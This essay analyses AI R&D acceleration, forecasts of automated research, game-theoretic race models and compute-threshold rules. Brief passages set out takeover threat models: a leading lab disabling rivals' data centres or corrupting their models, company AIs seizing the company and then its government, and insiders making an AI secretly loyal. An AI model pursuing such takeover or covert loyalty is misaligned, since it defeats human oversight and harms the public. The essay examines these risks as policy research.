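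The best outside evidence on progress itself comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's records, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other labs' models. Other labs may have accelerated less, or Anthropic's results may make the trend look steeper than it is.

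Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. But Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) says that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, which outsiders would most need to settle the dispute about chips. Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration shows clearly only if one counts Anthropic's unreleased models, and judges that it is several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

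Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues that doubling overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power for training. If each used to contribute half and only algorithms have sped up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. If labour and experiments matter equally in improving algorithms, that threefold gain takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Allowing for ideas having become harder to find, Cotra guesses about ten times. This is as if every researcher could do ten days' work in one day, which a company can't achieve by hiring.

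Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. This agrees with Cotra's figure but only weakly supports it. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. The tools are much better now, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

Tadepalli raises a more serious objection. If AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and those chips cause part of the speedup. Suppose software progress has tripled while the lab used four times as much research computing as it otherwise would have. The chips account for a factor of 4^0.45, or about 1.9, and AI for the remaining 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, AI's share is 43 percent. Tadepalli's own estimate is also below half. METR is confident that computing used for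 training didn't cause the acceleration, but computing for experiments is a separate input.

Both sides accept that AI is helping substantially, but its current effect on leads is modest. If progress is 1.4 times as fast as before, a three-month lead equals a little over four months of progress at the old pace. If progress is twice as fast, it equals six months. Cotra worries that the acceleration could compound. By simple extrapolation, uninterrupted compounding would lead to superintelligence within a year. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

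### How soon do researchers expect automation?

Dwarkesh Patel said in November that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. He cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish this share, along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the lab divides its computing power.

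Patel changed his mind largely because of mathematics, where AI went from solving school problems to solving famous open ones in about two years. He thinks the same skills suit AI research even better. A mathematician may care more about a new theory than about another proof, but an AI lab wants whatever makes its models better, even if nobody understands why it works. A lab can also measure success, for example by testing how well a model predicts text held back from training.

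A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing what to measure is most of the difficulty, since a model can learn to score well without becoming more useful. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) suggests measures that are harder to game, such as how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. Patel also funded a study of language-model training between 2019 and 2026, which found that better data explained more of the improvement than better network designs. Much of the data had improved through better filtering and machine-written text, which AI researchers produce without help from other experts. This weakens the objection that a shortage of data will stop recursive self-improvement, at least for the first stage of training. The objection remains strong for skills that a model can learn only from slow experience in the world.

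In their debate in late November, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to take over all AI research in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two forecasts differ much less than those dates suggest, since even Erdil's 20 percent is high enough that both men want governments to have a plan.

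Paul Christiano, who has long argued that AI would improve gradually, now expects fast change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. This is consistent with his older view, because progress can be very fast without any sudden jumps.

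The people who made these forecasts follow the field closely, but several of them know one another and rely on the same few sources. Their agreement that the risk is serious is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be. The disagreement about the software-only loop is harder to dismiss, because labs could test the question by holding research computing fixed and measuring how much additional AI labour achieves.

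### What would the leader have to do?

To make its advantage decisive, a leader would have to stop its rivals from catching up before its lead runs out. If a rival is three months behind on the same path, the leader has roughly three months. It could extend that time by disabling the rival's data centres, stealing or corrupting its models, or persuading a government to shut the rival down. These methods all rely on software or people, whereas weapons that take years to build would come too late unless the leader had first slowed everyone else.

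Whether a short lead is decisive also depends on the leader's size. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's 2019 argument, Christiano accepted that a major power could pull far enough ahead in technology to win a war easily, but he didn't think a company could. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company using AI to help it take over its own government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery". He usually also imagined that the company's AIs had taken over the company first. The company wouldn't need factories for this, but many officials, soldiers and voters would have to go along with the plan or fail to notice it.

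A reader proposed an upper limit on what a leader would need. Anyone who controlled more than half of the world's economic output could probably win by ordinary military force, without any untested form of persuasion. The reader found no good lower limit, because some conquerors in history had won with small technical advantages. Kokotajlo suggested listing the skills that might be enough to win and measuring each one. Until somebody does, we can't tell from a figure such as 30 months of progress whether a lead is decisive. Thirty months of progress in hacking could matter immediately, while the same progress in materials science might change nothing before rivals caught up.

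The leader could also waste its lead by hesitating. It might not trust its own AI enough to give it so much freedom, or might need months to test it. The leader might not want to dominate anyone, and if it tried, it could fail.

### Could a small project use the same loop?

A small project can rent automated researchers from a leading lab. If each of 15 people used $7,000 of agents a day, as OpenAI's heaviest users did in August, a year of 250 working days would cost the project about $26 million, while OpenAI would pay only its own costs for the same work. A well-funded neolab could afford that price, but most university groups couldn't.

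Rented AI doesn't close the gap in chips either. By Greenblatt's formula, a project with a twentieth of a lab's staff and chips makes software progress at a twentieth of the lab's pace. If AI makes both groups' labour ten times as productive, both speed up about 3.5 times and the ratio stays the same. If the lab's private model makes its labour ten times as productive but the rented model makes the project's only five times as productive, the project falls to about a twenty-ninth of the lab's pace. More chips may be hard to get at any price, since Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimates that about a third of the new computing power of 2026 is for OpenAI and Anthropic.

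A project whose experiments need few chips is in a much better position, because its main limit is labour. Byrnes's highest estimate is that a team of 15 would need two years to turn an unimpressive new method into superintelligence. If rented AI made the team ten times as fast, the work would take about ten weeks. The leading labs could speed up their own work on the method just as much, but they would have about ten weeks to notice it instead of two years.

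## Do more projects make a sudden milestone more dangerous?

More close rivals probably make an accident more likely, because each has less time to be careful, but they also make it harder for the winner to dominate everyone else. Small projects far behind the leaders hardly affect either danger unless one of them suddenly succeeds. Current rules would probably miss such a project, because they apply to a few named companies or to models that took an enormous amount of computing power to train.

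### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams that can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. The probability that this AI works is the winning team's *s*; otherwise, it causes a disaster.

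A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The upper limit *μ* determines how much skill matters. Almost any team can win by skipping precautions when *μ* is small, but a team gains little by doing so when *μ* is large.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cost is the added chance of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/*n*, so it comes to *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

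*s* = *μ* ÷ (*en*)

or *s* is 1 if this comes to more than 1. Additional teams reduce safety because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the winner's caution depends on Δ, the difference in capability between the best team and the second best. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's level, and its expected payoff would then be about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as the leader's safety is no higher than

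*s* = Δ ÷ *e*

A longer lead lets the leader be more careful, but it may also let the leader dominate everyone else. Any policy that changes the length of leads therefore reduces one danger and increases the other.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when *e* is 0.5:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *μ* = 1 | 5 teams, *μ* = 1 | 2 teams, *μ* = 5 | 5 teams, *μ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
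| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually make disaster more likely, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. More enmity always increases the danger. If *e* rises to 1, the three figures for two teams at *μ* = 1 become 50, 67 and 67 percent. Ignorance is always the safest condition. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to it, because developers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be.

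The model covers teams of broadly similar ability, because it draws all their capabilities from the same range, so a hundred tiny projects are not equivalent to a hundred teams. If capabilities are public, a project far behind the top two doesn't change Δ.

The race also ends with the first AI, although later builders could cause disasters too. If each project that builds AGI has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, ten such projects have about a 40 percent chance of causing at least one. The real risk would be lower if later builders learned from the first, but fast copying could still add danger after the race is over.

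### What later models change

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck in a race between two countries. A country's performance is still its capability minus its safety, but the better performer wins with probability

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × performance gap))

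where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a gap of 0.5, the better performer wins 73 percent of the time if *m* is 2 and 99 percent of the time if *m* is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then buys a much better chance of winning.

Luck also changes the effect of information. Countries compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability, but cut their precautions to win when they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that it is safer for both countries to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. Ignorance of a rival's progress can drive a race. Scientists on the American atomic bomb project feared that Germany would catch up, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

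A race is likely to be decisive when the new technology improves on an existing one. Competition to scale up language models fits that description better than the search for an unknown method, which a weak team may find by luck. By this reasoning, the leading labs gain more from cutting corners than small groups with unusual ideas do, though a small group may have nobody to spare for safety work.

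Hostility can also reverse the benefit of a long lead. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind will not use a risky technology before it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or the country is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the same model as showing that a larger gap reduces risk when hostility is low and increases it when hostility is high.

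Two models from 2026 deal directly with the number of companies. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. If more companies share the same total, more of it goes to speed and catastrophe becomes more likely. Above a certain number of companies, they all keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). Giving companies more resources makes AGI arrive sooner however many companies there are, but when there are few it can also make AGI safer.

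Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, put illustrative numbers on a similar race, in which each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. The race again covers the period from automated machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists.

| Labs | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
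|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Any number, under the best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Any number, under a common rule that allows 12 months' delay at most | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The differences between rows are more useful than the levels, which are not forecasts. Going from three labs to two helps about as much as a common rule that delays the labs by a year, and much less than one with no time limit. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, treats it as the upper end of a range, and adjusted the model until three labs spent half their computing power on research. All the figures assume that each lab causes a smaller share of the total danger as labs are added. If each lab is instead equally dangerous regardless of how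 many there are, adding labs can make each one slow down, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

Gan also found that if every lab published all its findings immediately, labs would slow to the pace set by the best common rule, because none could get ahead. Nick Bostrom expected openness to make the race closer and more dangerous. The two views are compatible because Gan's result requires complete and immediate publication, while real labs publish late, keep some research private, and have foreign rivals who read what they publish.

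The opportunity to slow down may come early. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers two companies whose models have become more capable than safety research can handle. If neither company is ahead, they can both agree to pause while their models are slightly past that point, but they race once the models are far past it. Racing remains possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI development.

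### One project or several?

Some people propose merging competing AGI projects to end the race between them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the effects of doing this in the West. Western companies would no longer have to outrun one another, though teams inside the project might still compete. The benefit could be modest if regulation would have slowed separate companies anyway. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because companies scrutinise their rivals' systems and some customers prefer safer products.

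Pooling chips might lengthen the American lead over China and leave more time for caution, but it might also lead China to merge its own projects, try harder to steal the model, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more generally that racing increases the chance that opponents will race too. Abiri doubts that such a race is worth winning at the expense of safety rules, because the advantage disappears within months while the damage from weaker rules lasts. That objection is weaker if automated research lets a leader do far more in those months.

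A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from government security agencies. But it would also attract more serious attacks, and a very large project could have more staff and buildings to protect than several small projects combined.

Forethought mainly objects that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose misconduct, no commercial pressure to sell its best models to everyone else, and close ties to one government. A few insiders could more easily make the AI secretly loyal to themselves. Forethought concludes that centralisation is "probably net bad", but stresses that this is very uncertain and that how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than which one is chosen.

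The same note suggests ways to keep a leader from getting too far ahead without merging projects. A government could require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute. Such rules would speed up copying and make a decisive advantage less likely. By the logic of Armstrong's model, they would also leave the leader less time for precautions.

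In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the main Western companies. The closest model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and the American government makes the main decisions. Allies could still withdraw, and the project would need their chip factories, researchers and electricity. Belfield thinks this would make a secret training run or a surprise attack harder to arrange, which should reassure rivals.

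Belfield ranks the partnership above private and purely national projects on legitimacy, safety, avoiding hostility, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. A national project ranks first on security, and private companies rank first on feasibility because they already exist. These rankings are one proponent's judgments, and Belfield acknowledges that the F-35 is notorious for delays and excess costs. Other plans would include more countries. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) looks for the best version of a project run by several governments, and a Forethought researcher tentatively judges in a note that such a project is feasible and desirable.

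Adding a careful project can also reduce the danger. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a public project that puts safety before speed can encourage private competitors to be more cautious.

Merging the leaders could improve the odds of the small projects left outside. Forethought expects a merged project to be more bureaucratic and possibly less innovative. In the earlier race model, the leaders have a combined success rate of 0.3 a year and the small projects 0.03, so a small project wins about 9 percent of the time. If the merger halved the leaders' rate to 0.15, a small project would win 0.03 ÷ 0.18, or about 17 percent of the time. The chance would be higher still if the merged project relied on a single method that failed. Belfield would eventually bring the remaining projects into the partnership, with access to advanced chips as the main incentive, but a group that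 needed few chips would have little reason to join.

### Who would notice an unexpected front-runner?

A large project about to overtake the leaders would be hard to hide from its chip supplier, its investors and the rival labs trying to hire its staff. But they might not notice a few people training a new kind of AI on rented chips, because such a group looks like thousands of other customers. Outside testers can compare only the models that somebody gives them, and even the leading labs have models they haven't released.

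Most proposals for closer monitoring also depend on size. Belfield suggests auditing the largest data centres and creating a register of advanced chips, which could begin with reports from six companies. In the scenario behind Gan's model of a pause between rival countries, inspectors count chips and check that training takes place only in audited data centres. Even there, the time to react shrinks because both sides keep adding chips. A follower that secretly broke the agreement would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but less than 6 after two years. In Gan's example, monitoring stops being worth its cost after about 19 months, or after about 32 if that cost halves.

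Some developers cannot legally go unnoticed. Three sets of rules matter most here, and they differ in whom they cover. The costs below assume that a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rents for $2 an hour.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Cost of reaching the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or that the European Commission designates | About $14 million |
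| California's frontier AI law | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for those with revenue above $500 million a year | About $140 million |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) | No threshold |

The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk, meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU. The provider must then evaluate the model and report serious incidents, according to the Commission's guidelines (reproduced in PPC Land, 2025). It can contest the presumption by showing that the model isn't capable enough to pose such a risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities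 or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

The 10²⁵ threshold dates from 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and governments. The Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, still lists that figure, along with a duty to change it when technical progress makes that necessary.

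California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, counts later fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. All developers above the threshold must publish information about new frontier models and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A neolab without much revenue can therefore train a very large model without having to publish a plan.

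The six companies signed the voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. Gan notes that it sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Audits could still help without slowing the companies. In Gan's model, raising every lab's share of computing for safety from 5 to 25 percent cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent, even though the labs race faster in response.

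### Rules for a race won by scale

Thresholds based on computing power have the practical advantage that regulators can apply them before training begins, whereas developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Large training runs also need expensive equipment that is hard to hide. Belfield estimated in 2024 that international rules could focus on the 5 to 10 biggest companies, but wrote that the case for international institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms ended the dependence on scale.

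The rules do cover well-funded newcomers that use familiar methods. With roughly 90,000 H100 equivalents, Reflection AI could pass the European threshold in a little over three days and the Californian one in about a month. But as algorithms improve, more capable models can be trained without passing a fixed threshold. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023. If algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient every year, matching it in 2026 takes about 9 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the European threshold. DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 with an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is also below that threshold.

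A new method that needed little compute would escape these rules much more easily. Steven Byrnes estimates that training a human-level AI would take about 2 × 10²² operations, which is a five-hundredth of the European threshold and a five-thousandth of the Californian one. The accord would apply only if one of its six signatories found the method. The Commission's power to designate smaller models is the best safeguard among these rules, but the Commission would have to know that the model existed. The AI Act applies to models that companies place on the European market, so a group that kept its model to itself might fall outside the law.

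Lowering the thresholds enough to catch such a project would be impractical. By Byrnes's figures, the training run would cost only about $28,000, so the rules would also cover a vast number of ordinary research projects. A rule that applied to dangerous capabilities, however they were achieved, would be better targeted, but someone would still have to test the system, and the developer might be the only one able to.

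### Surprises about pace and surprises about who leads

Forecasters have recently been wrong mainly about the pace of AI. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94 percent by September.

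The identity of the leaders has been much less surprising. The revenue question already listed the right two companies. In 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic a combined 74 percent chance of developing the first AGI, and in late 2026 the same three have the most capable models. DeepSeek's R1 startled many people in January 2025 by showing how quickly a follower could catch up, but it did not take the lead.

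This record does little to rule out an upset. If an outsider had a 5 percent chance of taking the lead each year, three years without an upset would still be 86 percent likely. Misjudging the pace also makes an upset harder to handle, since a government that expects several years to write rules for a new method may have only months.
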